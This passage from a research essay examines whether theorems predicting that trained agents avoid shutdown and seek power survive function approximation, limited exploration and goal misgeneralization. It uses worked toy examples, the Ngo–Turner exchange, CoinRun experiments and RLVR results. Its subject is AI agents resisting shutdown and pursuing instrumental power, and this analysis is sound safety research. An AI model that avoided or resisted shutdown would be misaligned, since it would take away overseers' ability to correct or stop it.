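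In this example, shutdown is at position 0, room A at 1 and room B at −1. Unless a line is flat, its highest point is at one end, so the agent can never prefer the outcome in the middle. If shutdown is worth 10, room A 5 and room B 0, the fitted line gives room A 7.5, shutdown 5 and room B 2.5, so the agent passes up a reward of 10 to collect 5. It goes right in all six orders of the three rewards, although going right is best in only four.

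If shutdown is instead at 1, room A at 0 and room B at −1, the slope of the line is half the difference between shutdown's reward and room B's. The agent therefore shuts down whenever shutdown has a higher reward than room B, which happens in three of the six orders. Room A's reward doesn't affect the choice, even when it is the 10.

Finally, suppose we drop the intercept a, so that the estimate is just bx, and set x to 1 for shutdown and 0 for both rooms. The estimate for each room is always 0, and the estimate for shutdown equals its true reward. The agent shuts down in the four orders where that reward is 10 or 5. In the other two, the reward for shutdown is 0, so all three estimates tie.

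| How the agent computes values | Orders favouring the rooms | Orders favouring shutdown | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Line, shutdown in the middle | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Line, shutdown at one end | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Line without intercept, both rooms at 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Approximation can therefore strengthen, erase or reverse the tendency to survive. Every row has the same environment and six reward functions, so we can't identify a trained agent's row by counting outcomes.

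The result in the last row also changes if we shift every reward by the same amount. If we add 1, the agent shuts down in all six orders. If we subtract 10, it favours the rooms in four and ties in two. Neither shift would affect an optimal agent's choice, because the same outcome would still have the highest reward. A developer could easily regard the choice between rewarding success and penalising failure as a convention, but it can change whether this agent favours shutdown.

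The retargetability theorem can still cover some of these agents, but with a different multiple. When shutdown is at one end of the line, swapping its reward with room B's always reverses the slope, so the agent always switches from shutdown to room B. Swapping with room A often changes nothing. With one reliable swap instead of two, the theorem guarantees that the agent chooses a room in at least half of the orbit, and it does so in exactly half. For the line without an intercept, no swap makes the agent prefer a room, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee depends on how many swaps change the trained agent's choice, which can be fewer than the number of rooms.

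A curve with one more parameter would fit all three rewards exactly and restore the four-in-six majority. Real networks have billions of parameters, which would be enough to remove the problem in a three-outcome world. But a language model has to share its parameters across its inputs, and a network that can represent the right choice still has to learn it.

### One parameter for two decisions

Many networks output actions directly without estimating values, and they have the same problem. Suppose (again as an illustration) that a single number p sets both the chance of going right at the start and the chance of entering room A at the junction. If S, A and B are the rewards of shutdown and the two rooms, the agent's expected reward is

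J(p) = (1 − p)S + p²A + p(1 − p)B.

This agent can't reach room B reliably, because its probability of getting there is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. When room B is worth 10, shutdown 5 and room A 0, the best p is 1/4, and the agent shuts down 75% of the time. With a table, it would go to room B every time.

In other orders the best policy exists, but training may miss it. If room A is worth 10, shutdown 5 and room B 0, the best p is 1, which always leads to room A. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves p in the direction that raises J. The slope of J here is 20p − 5, which is negative when p is below 1/4 and positive when it is above, so an agent that starts at p = 0.5 learns to enter room A, while one that starts at p = 0.2 learns to shut down.

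Over the whole orbit, an agent with a starting weight of 0.5 ends up mostly shutting down in three orders, and one with a starting weight of 0.2 does so in four, although the rewards and the environment are the same.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out that the search for a good policy is usually non-convex, so hill-climbing methods such as gradient ascent may not reach the best one. They also generalise a family of methods which guarantee that expected reward never falls from one update to the next, even under partial observation. That guarantee is useful, but it doesn't rule out the failure above. As p falls from 0.2 to 0, the agent's expected reward keeps rising, from 4.4 to 5, and the agent never finds the reward of 10.

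### How small the errors have to be

There is a simple condition under which approximation does no harm. Suppose that, for every reward function in the orbit, the agent's estimate of every option is within e of the option's true value. If option x is worth more than option y by over 2e, then

estimate of x ≥ value of x − e > value of y + e ≥ estimate of y.

The agent therefore still ranks x above y. It makes the same choice as it would with a table whenever the value gap is above 2e. This bound is derived here with one line of algebra.

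In the three-outcome example with rewards 10, 5 and 0, the rewards for shutdown and the better room differ by at least 5 in every order. Any e below 2.5 therefore preserves all six choices and the four-in-six majority. The lines in the previous example exceed this limit, with errors of up to 5 for the two with an intercept and up to 10 for the one without.

The size of the error e that can be allowed depends on the rewards. With rewards of 10, 8 and 0, the smallest gap is 2, so e has to be below 1. If the three rewards are independent draws from 0 to 10 and e is 0.5, the bound guarantees that the agent goes right in about 57% of cases, compared with 67% for an agent that makes no errors. With a thousand rooms, the bound guarantees this in about 90% of cases. Confusing one room with another doesn't affect these percentages, since only the comparison between shutdown and the best room matters.

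These figures assume that every error falls in the worst direction. Random errors tend to favour the larger set. Suppose shutdown and both rooms are each worth 5, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. At least one room then has a higher estimate than shutdown in 37.5% of cases, and shutdown has a higher estimate than both rooms in 12.5%. With ten rooms, the figures are about 50% and 0.05%, because at least one room is almost certain to be overestimated.

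The same argument applies to agents that output probabilities. In the four orders where the Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 favours the rooms, its chance of shutting down is at most 0.7%. A network's chance of shutting down could differ from the agent's by 49 percentage points in each of those orders, and the network would still favour the rooms.

Errors can also build up over time, because methods that learn long-run values usually update each state's estimate from the estimate for the next state. If each update adds an error of at most d, the total can approach d/(1 − γ), which is 100d when γ is 0.99. This matters less for permanent shutdown, because the difference between outcomes accumulates too. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 and γ = 0.99, any d below about 2.4 preserves all six choices. If the agent were choosing between one-off rewards that differ by 5, d would have to be below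 0.025. Staying on is therefore one of the easier instrumental choices for an approximate learner to get right.

### Why training rarely supplies such a bound

Bootstrapping means using one estimate to update another, and it can produce large errors when the estimates share parameters. The risk is greatest with off-policy data, in which states appear at different frequencies than they would under the agent's own policy.

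A standard textbook example has two states and one parameter w. The network values the first state at w and the second at 2w. The first state leads to the second and neither gives any reward, so both are really worth 0. With a learning rate α, an update on the first state changes w to

w + α(γ · 2w − w).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update from the first state multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1 and the data contain only that state, w reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. If the data also contain the second state equally often, with the episode ending there, each update from the second state multiplies w by 0.6 and the estimates shrink towards the correct value. A table's estimates would not grow without bound on either set of data.

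Suppose that these two states are the junction and a worthless room, and that the agent separately stores the correct value of shutdown, 5. After 21 updates on the first state alone, its estimate for the junction rises above 5, so it goes right instead of shutting down, even though going right earns nothing. Now suppose that w starts at −1 and shutdown is worth −5. After 21 updates, the estimate for the junction falls below −5, so the agent shuts down to avoid a harmless room. Whether the agent appears to seek survival therefore depends on the sign of the starting weight.

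Engineers reduce this risk, for example by computing the targets with an older copy of the network that changes more slowly. Such methods often keep training stable, but the result can still be inaccurate, as with the fitted line, which settles down with errors of 5.

Some accuracy guarantees exist under strong assumptions. One classical result applies when an agent evaluates a fixed policy on data from that policy, using estimates that are linear in their parameters. The estimates converge, and their error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any parameter setting could achieve. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also mention a proof that certain algorithms find the optimal policy for linear systems with quadratic costs if the data meet a coverage condition. Neither result applies to a network that reads camera images or email.

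Even where a guarantee applies, it often bounds the average error over the data, which is what training normally reduces. The 2e argument requires a bound on the largest error over all options. With an average error of 0.1, the estimate for an outcome that makes up 1% of the data could be off by 10, and shutdown may well be such an outcome. The argument also requires the same accuracy for every reward function in the orbit.

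For most deep reinforcement learning agents, nobody can calculate e in advance. In a small simulation, we can measure it by training the agent on each permuted reward and comparing its estimates with the true values.

### From the limit of training to finite time

Turner and Tadepalli suggest another way to extend results about ideal agents to real training. Let p_t be the decision rule that a procedure has produced after t steps, and suppose that its choice probabilities approach those of a limiting rule p for every parameter. They conjecture that if p favours the larger set by at least n to one in every orbit, then under "rather mild conditions" p_t also does so from some finite time onwards.

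For a single orbit without ties in the limit, the counts under p_t eventually equal those under the limiting rule p. The orbit is finite because a finite list of outcomes has finitely many permutations. For each member, p gives one side a higher probability than the other by some margin. After enough steps, each side's probability under p_t stays within less than half that margin of its limit, so the same side is ahead. From the latest of these times onward, p_t and p favour the same side for every member, so the counts are equal.

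The wait can affect what the agent does. Suppose a network starts with all estimates at 0, and each update closes half of the remaining error for shutdown but only a tenth for each room. The rewards are 10, 5 and 0. In the orders where shutdown is worth 5, the estimates after six updates are 4.92 for shutdown and 4.69 for the better room, so the agent still shuts down. After seven they are 4.96 and 5.22, and it goes right. Across all six orders, the agent favours shutdown in four up to the sixth update and the rooms in four from the seventh.

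No single waiting time covers all orbits. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the same network needs 22 updates before the majority switches to the rooms. It needs 44 with a middle reward of 9.9, and 66 with 9.99. We can make the wait as long as we like by moving the middle reward closer to 10. If the conjecture means one finite time for all reward functions, it is false for this network. It would hold for a finite list of reward functions, or if the margins had a minimum size and the network converged at a uniform rate.

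Ties cause a worse failure, because more training doesn't fix it. The satisficer with a threshold of 3 favours the rooms in two orders and ties in four, which satisfies the theorem. If a network learns to imitate it but always picks shutdown slightly too often, by an amount that shrinks towards zero without reaching it, then at every finite time the network favours shutdown in the four tied orders and the rooms in only two. The network therefore never has the tendency during training, although the rule it converges to does.

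Turner and Tadepalli's example is value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates a table of state values. Each sweep through the table multiplies the largest possible error by γ. In the three-outcome example with γ = 0.9, going left and going right differ in value by at least 36 in every order, so by the 2e bound an error below 18 can't change which one ranks higher. A table that starts with errors of up to 100 reaches that level within 17 sweeps, and one that starts with errors of up to 1,000 does so within 39. As they suggest, the effect of a random starting table shrinks with repeated sweeps.

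Another finite-time result covers a simple learner choosing the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, where it can move down, up, left or right, or jump. The agent tries these actions for a fixed number of trials, mostly repeating the best one so far and sometimes choosing at random, and then settles on the action with the highest estimate. In every orbit, at least four times as many reward functions favour the other four actions as favour moving down. The proof covers a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each action and treats all the actions alike, which a network with shared parameters generally does not do.

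The conjecture also assumes that the limit has the tendency. Value iteration converges to an optimal policy from any starting table. The agent with one parameter for two decisions also converges, but from p = 0.2 it converges to shutting down in most orders, and more training only brings it closer to that. For a neural network, finding the limit is usually the harder problem.

### Power for agents that aren't optimal

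POWER measures what an optimal agent could achieve from a state, and this can overstate what a real one can do. Turner and colleagues note in an appendix that there is a policy under which you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a version for limited agents. Let pol be a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy that the agent would actually follow. Then

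POWER_pol(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) · V_pol(s′, γ)].

Here s′ is the next state, V_pol is the value the agent actually obtains from there, and the average runs over reward functions, the agent's actions and the next states. At γ = 1, the formula uses the limit as γ approaches 1. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

The paper's example is an environment where the number of available actions has about ten billion digits. From the starting state, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will in practice never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth states.

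With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an optimal agent has a POWER of 3/4 on the right, where it can pick the best of three final states, and 2/3 on the left. The limited agent also has 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right, where it can reach just one final state. It therefore has more power by going left, unlike an optimal agent. An agent can also gain power by learning, on this definition. At the start, its POWER_pol is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach three final states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five.

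The table below gives POWER_pol for the fitted lines, with γ close to 1 and the rewards 10, 5 and 0 in random order. We assume the agent uses its line both at the start and at the junction, and breaks ties at random.

| How the agent computes values | Start | Junction | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Line, shutdown in the middle | 8.3 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Line, shutdown at one end | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5 |
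| Line without intercept, both rooms at 0 | 6.7 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, staying on gives the agent no more power than shutting down, because it can't tell the rooms apart well enough to benefit from having two. With shutdown at one end, the junction gives the agent more power, but the agent goes there in only half of the orders. An agent that misjudges its options may also misjudge which states give it power, so we can't use a higher POWER_pol to predict where it will go.

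The appendix defines and illustrates this kind of power but doesn't prove that limited agents tend to seek it. To calculate it for a neural network, we would have to know what training would produce for each reward function in the distribution. The retargetability theorem requires the same information.

### The argument between Ngo and Turner

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against the focus on optimal policies in an online exchange with Alexander Turner, before Turner changed his mind about the theorems. Turner had pointed out that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, but he conceded that the proofs he knew of were for tabular algorithms, which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo replied that almost none of the non-trivial theory holds under function approximation, so there is almost no non-trivial agent for which anyone has proved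 convergence. He added that everyone chooses a method that works over one that has a proof.

He also thought that convergence was irrelevant, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would need infinite computation. He compared an optimal tabular policy to a cheat sheet, which can look like skill in very simple cases but isn't skill. He thought he could predict an agent's behavior without knowing the optimal policy. For example, he knew almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, would not take over the world.

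Turner defended the theorems as a first step, in which researchers solve a simplified case and then ask which real-world differences matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications mislead the people who study them, and that Turner had not yet shown that his was helpful.

Turner's best reply was that optimality can still predict behavior whose benefits a capable agent wouldn't overlook. He accepted that some predictions from optimality are worthless. For example, an optimal agent would carry out any convoluted series of actions that made it all-powerful, but we can't expect the same of agents that can't find those actions. Avoiding shutdown is different, because people can see that staying on helps an agent achieve most goals, and an agent at least as capable as people can see it too. He said he couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's opening move, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let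 him win in two moves.

This is a good argument for agents that choose plans by comparing their consequences for some goal. The cheat-sheet objection doesn't apply to it, because the argument relies on an easy inference, not a perfect policy. But it doesn't establish whether training produces such agents. Ngo suggested that a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck in a local optimum before it learned anything resembling a goal. He also raised the possibility that networks learn rules of conduct easily but planning only with difficulty, in which case they could do well on almost any reward function without developing instrumental goals. Thorstad similarly distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue power, and notes that arguments from the first to the second often assume an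 agent that optimises its goals.

Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that failing to listen had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for the utility functions a trained agent might use in its own planning, but no longer thought those implications came through optimal policies for a reward function.

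His reason was the earlier objection that a trained agent need not pursue reward. In policy-gradient methods, the kind of training he had in mind, reward determines which of the agent's recent computations an update strengthens. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, but they don't necessarily make the robot pursue button presses.

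Turner used an analogy with drugs to explain why convergence theorems, which seem to imply otherwise, don't apply. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would pass its high value back, state by state, until your policy was to go and get it. People aren't forced into addiction like this, because they don't try everything. An agent that tried every action at least once, as many convergence proofs require, would soon destroy itself. Turner and Tadepalli include a short version of this warning in a footnote. A later version of the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues states that it assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and gives chess as a case where this is roughly true.

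Turner has since qualified the argument as it applies to language models. These models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to seek it. He now considers this more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to happen by default. If he is right, even a network that passed the 2e test on its training rewards might not pursue those rewards in other situations. Its goals would depend on how each update to the shared parameters generalises.

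Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, extends the criticism to counting arguments about neural networks in general, and lists his own two papers as examples of irrelevant counting. His example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers by training on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all functions that answer those 992 correctly get most of the others wrong, because matching the 992 doesn't constrain their other answers. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems. But such networks do learn to answer new problems correctly, because training is much more likely to find some functions than others.

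The example shows that what most functions do can be a very bad guide to what a network learns, but not that networks tend to accept shutdown. When shutdown was in the middle of the line, it was avoided in all six orders, more often than the count predicted. An architecture's bias can therefore strengthen a tendency to survive as easily as remove it.

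## Checking states that the agent never visited in training

The errors in the previous section can arise even when an agent has tried every option, and real agents try only a tiny fraction of their options. Turner and Tadepalli argue that rewards can't steer an agent towards an option it never finds in training, so poor exploration weakens any tendency to survive. By contrast, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) argues that training doesn't determine the rewards of unvisited states, so most of the goals an agent could have learned favour avoiding shutdown in those states.

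### Options that the agent never finds

Turner and Tadepalli base their argument on the version of Montezuma's Revenge in which the reward depends on the items a player holds at the end. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in published tests, so Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the key in the first room. The player needs that key to leave, and all the other items are in other rooms. DQN therefore gets zero reward however many points a developer assigns to each item. It learns the same behaviour under every set of these weights, so permuting them cannot make it leave the room.

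An algorithm that could also explore the three rooms to the right would find a sword there. Suppose all the weights are positive and different. If this algorithm stays in the first room for the key, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, so swapping those two weights makes it leave. One such swap is enough for the retargetability theorem to guarantee that at least half of every orbit favours leaving.

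Go-Explore (2021) stores the places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to find many more combinations of items and so be even more retargetable, but they did not train it on permuted weights.

Turner and Tadepalli also give a more extreme example, in which a developer rewards only the starting state of a game. Any reasonable algorithm then learns to stay put. If the developer moves the reward to the end of the game, only an algorithm that explores very well learns to get there. In 2022, they thought that real-world agents didn't resist shutdown for a similar reason, because the agents couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions at all. Any safety that comes from this limitation disappears as agents get better.

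In the three-outcome example, suppose the agent picks the best of the outcomes it has found.

| What the agent has found | Orders in which it goes right |
|---|---|
| Shutdown only | 0 of 6 |
| Shutdown and one room | 3 of 6 |
| Shutdown and both rooms | 4 of 6 |
| Both rooms but not shutdown | 6 of 6 |

Even limited exploration matters. An agent that has found only nine of a thousand rooms still goes right in nine tenths of the orbit. The last row describes an agent that nobody ever shut down in training. It always goes right, but only because it doesn't know about the alternative, so we can't infer from its behaviour what it would do if someone showed it an off switch.

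### How much exploration the proof needs

Turner and Tadepalli's proof about the simple learner in the previous section, which chooses the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, includes a bound on how well it explores. On each of T trials, ε is the chance that it tries one of the other four actions at random instead of repeating the best so far. Since the rewards never vary, trying an action once is enough to learn its value. The chance of missing the best action on any one trial is at most 1 − ε/4, so the learner ends up choosing the best action with probability at least

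1 − (1 − ε/4)^T.

The proof sets T to 100 and treats this probability as approximately 1, without saying what ε is. The bound is about 0.92 if ε is 0.1 but only about 0.22 if ε is 0.01, so the approximation doesn't follow.

The argument doesn't require near-certainty. To favour an action, the learner only has to choose it more than half the time, and the bound passes one half after 28 trials if ε is 0.1 and after 277 if ε is 0.01. With fewer trials, the outcome depends on the learner's initial estimates and how it breaks ties. If every reward is positive, every estimate starts at 0, and the learner breaks ties by moving down, it moves down on the first trial, gets a reward, and keeps moving down until it happens to try a better action. With ε at 0.01, after 100 trials it still moves down in 78% of runs if one other action is better, in 61% if two are, and in 47% if three are. It therefore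 favours moving down in three fifths of every orbit with five different rewards. With ε at 0.1, it does so in only one fifth, as the theorem implies.

This learner has to find only one action. DQN's task in the first room is roughly like finding a particular sequence of ten moves, with five choices at each move, which random play would produce about once in ten million attempts.

### Goals that training does not rule out

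Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a goal in training. They represent this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the developers used. They divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not.

Their definition 6 introduces the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state the agent visited. Definition 7 then places the agent in an unvisited state where one action leads with certainty to shutdown, a terminal state that the agent has not visited either. All rewards are zero or more.

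The proof compares shutdown with recurrent states, meaning states to which the agent can keep returning. In this set-up the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect a recurrent state's reward again and again. The discounted visit count V adds up those repeat visits:

V = the expected value of Σ γ^(t−1), summed over every step t at which the agent is in the state.

If an agent reaches a state at step 5 and stays there, V is γ⁴/(1 − γ), or about 6.6 when γ is 0.9.

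Proposition 3 says that if shutdown is optimal under some reward function and V is above 1 for a recurrent state, then swapping the rewards of that state and shutdown makes shutdown suboptimal. For example, suppose shutdown is worth 30 and the recurrent state is worth 2 per visit. Staying in that state is worth about 13 in total, less than 30, so the agent may shut down. After the swap, shutdown is worth 2 and staying is worth about 197. In general, if r is the recurrent state's reward and s is the shutdown reward, shutdown can be optimal only if

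s ≥ V · r > r.

After the swap, staying in the recurrent state has value V · s and shutdown has value r. V · s is greater than s, and therefore greater than r.

These swaps change only the rewards of unvisited states, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new reward function still fits the training behaviour. Each suitable recurrent state gives a different swap, which moves the high shutdown reward to a different place. With n such states, theorem 2 satisfies the conditions of the retargetability theorem, so, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or nine tenths if n is nine.

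A recurrent state is suitable only if the discount rate is high enough to make V exceed 1.

| How the agent visits the state | Discount rate must be above about |
|---|---|
| Reaches it at step 2 and stays | 0.50 |
| Reaches it at step 5 and stays | 0.72 |
| Reaches it at step 5 and returns every ten steps | 0.90 |
| Reaches it at step 50 and stays | 0.94 |

As γ approaches 1, every recurrent state the agent can reach becomes suitable, so a patient agent in a large new environment could have a very large n.

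### Testing the assumptions one by one

The agent's tendency to go right depends heavily on the assumption that it receives the shutdown reward only once. In the three-outcome example with γ = 0.9, the agent reaches a room at step 2, so V is 9. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, it now goes right in all six orders, because a room with reward 5 yields 45 in total and shutdown yields at most 10. The number of rooms has little effect. If we remove room B and keep only the rewards 10 and 5, the agent still goes right in both orders.

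If the agent keeps receiving reward after shutdown, as in the 2021 theorems, proposition 3 can fail. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 8 at every step, and another state, which the agent reaches at step 5, gives 10 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is 80 for shutdown and about 66 for the other state. Swapping the two rewards changes these totals to 100 and about 52, so the agent shuts down either way. Whether reward should continue after shutdown depends on the goal. An agent whose goal is to make deliveries gets nothing more once it is off, but a goal of keeping a building quiet may be satisfied for as long as the machine stays off.

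The rewards also have to be non-negative. With rewards of 10, 6 and 1, and the shutdown reward given only once, the agent goes right in all six orders. If we subtract 11 from each, the rewards become −1, −5 and −10, and it goes right in only two. The agent now receives a penalty at every step until it shuts down. An agent that learned to minimise penalties could therefore tend to choose shutdown instead of avoiding it.

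Zero rewards cause a smaller problem. If a goal gives zero reward to every new state, shutdown ties with every other option and swapping the states' rewards changes nothing, so the strict inequality in the proof fails. An agent that accepted shutdown whenever its options tied would not be retargetable from such a goal. This case could be common, since a goal of collecting coins gives zero reward to every state of a world without coins.

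Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. The proof could probably do without this assumption by counting only unvisited recurrent states. It matters more whether the agent could have reached the new state from its training states. Suppose that in training it received a reward of 5 per step and never tried a door that leads to the new state. Behind the door, shutdown gives a reward of 20 once and another state gives 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, staying put has a discounted return of 50 and going through the door has a return of at most 18, so the agent's training behaviour was optimal. If we swap the two rewards behind the door, going through it can have a return of 180, so the training behaviour is no longer optimal and the swapped reward function is not in the training-compatible set.

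This problem doesn't arise if "optimal on the training data" means optimal among only the outcomes that the agent experienced, or if developers put the agent somewhere it could never have reached. The theorem is therefore a better fit for a robot whose owners move it to another building than for one that opens a cupboard it could have opened during training but didn't.

The strongest assumption is that training draws the agent's goal uniformly from the compatible set. Strictly, no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded set of reward functions, but the argument requires only that the swapped versions be equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar present the uniformity assumption, and the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all, as simplifications for later work to examine. Thorstad's objection to counting permutations applies here too. Training-compatible goals all fit the agent's past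 behaviour, but that doesn't make them equally likely.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that a threat is less worrying if designers can easily fix it. An obvious fix to try is shutting the agent down regularly in training, so that the shutdown state is no longer unvisited and theorem 2 doesn't apply to it. Read literally, however, definition 5 implies that a different off switch in a different building leads to a new state, whose reward is again undetermined. Whether training with one switch carries over to another depends on how the agent generalises, which the theorem doesn't address.

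### When new states share old features

A table could hold any reward for a new state, but a neural network computes its response to that state from features it also used in training. Training can therefore determine some rewards that Krakovna and Kramar treat as undetermined.

Suppose a cleaning robot's goal is a weighted sum of two features, dust collected and energy saved, with positive weights α₁ and α₂. In training, it gives up 3 units of energy to collect 2 units of dust, but it won't give up 5 units of energy for the same amount of dust. This behaviour is optimal only if α₁ is between 1.5 and 2.5 times α₂. Its owners then take it to a new building, where it can either shut down and save 7 units of energy or enter a room and collect 5 units of dust. If we set α₂ to 1, shutdown is worth 7 and the room is worth between 7.5 and 12.5, so every training-compatible goal of this form favours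 the room.

If shutting down would save 13 units, shutdown is the better choice under every such goal instead. Adding more rooms with 5 units of dust would change neither result. The robot has never visited any of these states, but their rewards depend on weights that its training has nearly fixed, so we can't swap the rewards freely. The swapped reward functions don't belong to the set, so the second condition of the retargetability theorem fails.

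Training data don't fully determine the reward for a new state if it has a feature that never appeared in training. Suppose the robot has an input that is 1 when it is off and 0 otherwise, and that it was on throughout training. Its behaviour in training is then consistent with any weight on this input. But gradient descent on a linear model changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on an input that is always 0 keeps its starting value. The reward the robot assigns to being off therefore depends on how the programmers initialised the network. They usually start weights near zero, which is quite different from drawing the shutdown reward from the same distribution as all the other rewards.

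### What networks did in CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player runs from the left end of a level towards a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still moved competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the reward, is called goal misgeneralization.

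Krakovna and Kramar use this game as their example of a training-compatible set. The set contains goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level, since the two coincide in training. By their definition, it also contains a goal that rewards getting the coin in every training level and jumping into lava everywhere else. That goal is consistent with how the agents behaved in training, but they did nothing like it outside training. If goals were drawn uniformly from the set, arbitrary goals like this one would be much more common than the simple goal the agents seemed to follow.

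Shared features help explain the difference. Suppose a linear model predicts reward from two inputs. The first is 1 when the coin is present, and the second is 2 at the end of the level, because the end wall is easier to see. In training, the two inputs always occur together and the reward is 10, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 10 fit perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 4, so the model predicts a reward of 2 for the coin alone and 8 for the end of the level alone. Langosco and colleagues similarly expect agents to learn stand-ins for the reward that are easier for the network to represent or that provide more frequent feedback.

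Measured by coins collected, the effect was smaller than "ignored the coin" may suggest. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that just runs right often bumps into the coin. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

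Langosco and colleagues found that agents generalised much better when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Those agents had never seen a coin in the left-hand part of a level, so their behaviour in training did not constrain rewards there, yet they generalised as the designers wanted.

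Other environments needed more variety in training. Agents trained in a maze where cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a larger region in training, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents that had trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. Both choices fit the training equally well, so counting the goals compatible with training gives no reason to expect such a lopsided result.

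The experiments also help test whether an agent has a single goal. The CoinRun agents had two trained parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place that the critic valued most. So we can't infer the agent's goal from its value estimates. The agent could still have a goal in Krakovna and Kramar's sense, because a reward function for moving right could describe the actor's behaviour.

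An agent may also have no recognisable goal in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues describe a policy that has memorised a route through a maze and moves randomly when it starts somewhere else. In a small grid, they tested a formal method for distinguishing such a policy from a goal-directed one. The method put the probability of being goal-directed at over 99.9% for an agent that headed for the wrong place, but only about 7% for the one with the memorised route. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments. Of these two agents, Theorem 2 covers only the one that heads competently for the wrong place.

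None of these experiments included an off switch. The agents avoided enemies in levels they had never seen, but they had learned to avoid enemies in training. The results support the general claim that a network's behaviour in a new state usually resembles its behaviour in similar states from training, but they don't show which of those states a network will treat as similar to shutdown.

### Which lesson fits language models

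Developers pretrain a language model to predict a huge amount of text, then often train it further with reinforcement learning. The pretrained model, or base model, can describe off switches, backups and ways to delay an administrator without ever having used them. This weakens both arguments about unvisited states. The model can choose an option that it never tried in reinforcement learning, unlike DQN, which could not seek a sword that it had never seen. Pretraining has also already shaped the model's response to shutdown, so that response isn't an open question.

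Reinforcement learning can still strengthen only behaviour that the model produces. Researchers have studied how much this limits training, mostly on mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes correct solutions more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if every solution is wrong, there is no reward to learn from. The model therefore gets no signal from the hardest problems, much as DQN gets none from the sword, and the paper proposes a curriculum to overcome this limit.

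In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure known as pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k was large. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised success on single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions.

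A base model with hundreds of attempts may get some answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a solution only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that RLVR then helps at every k. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. The base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 very hard school mathematics problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for those problems, but the sample is small.

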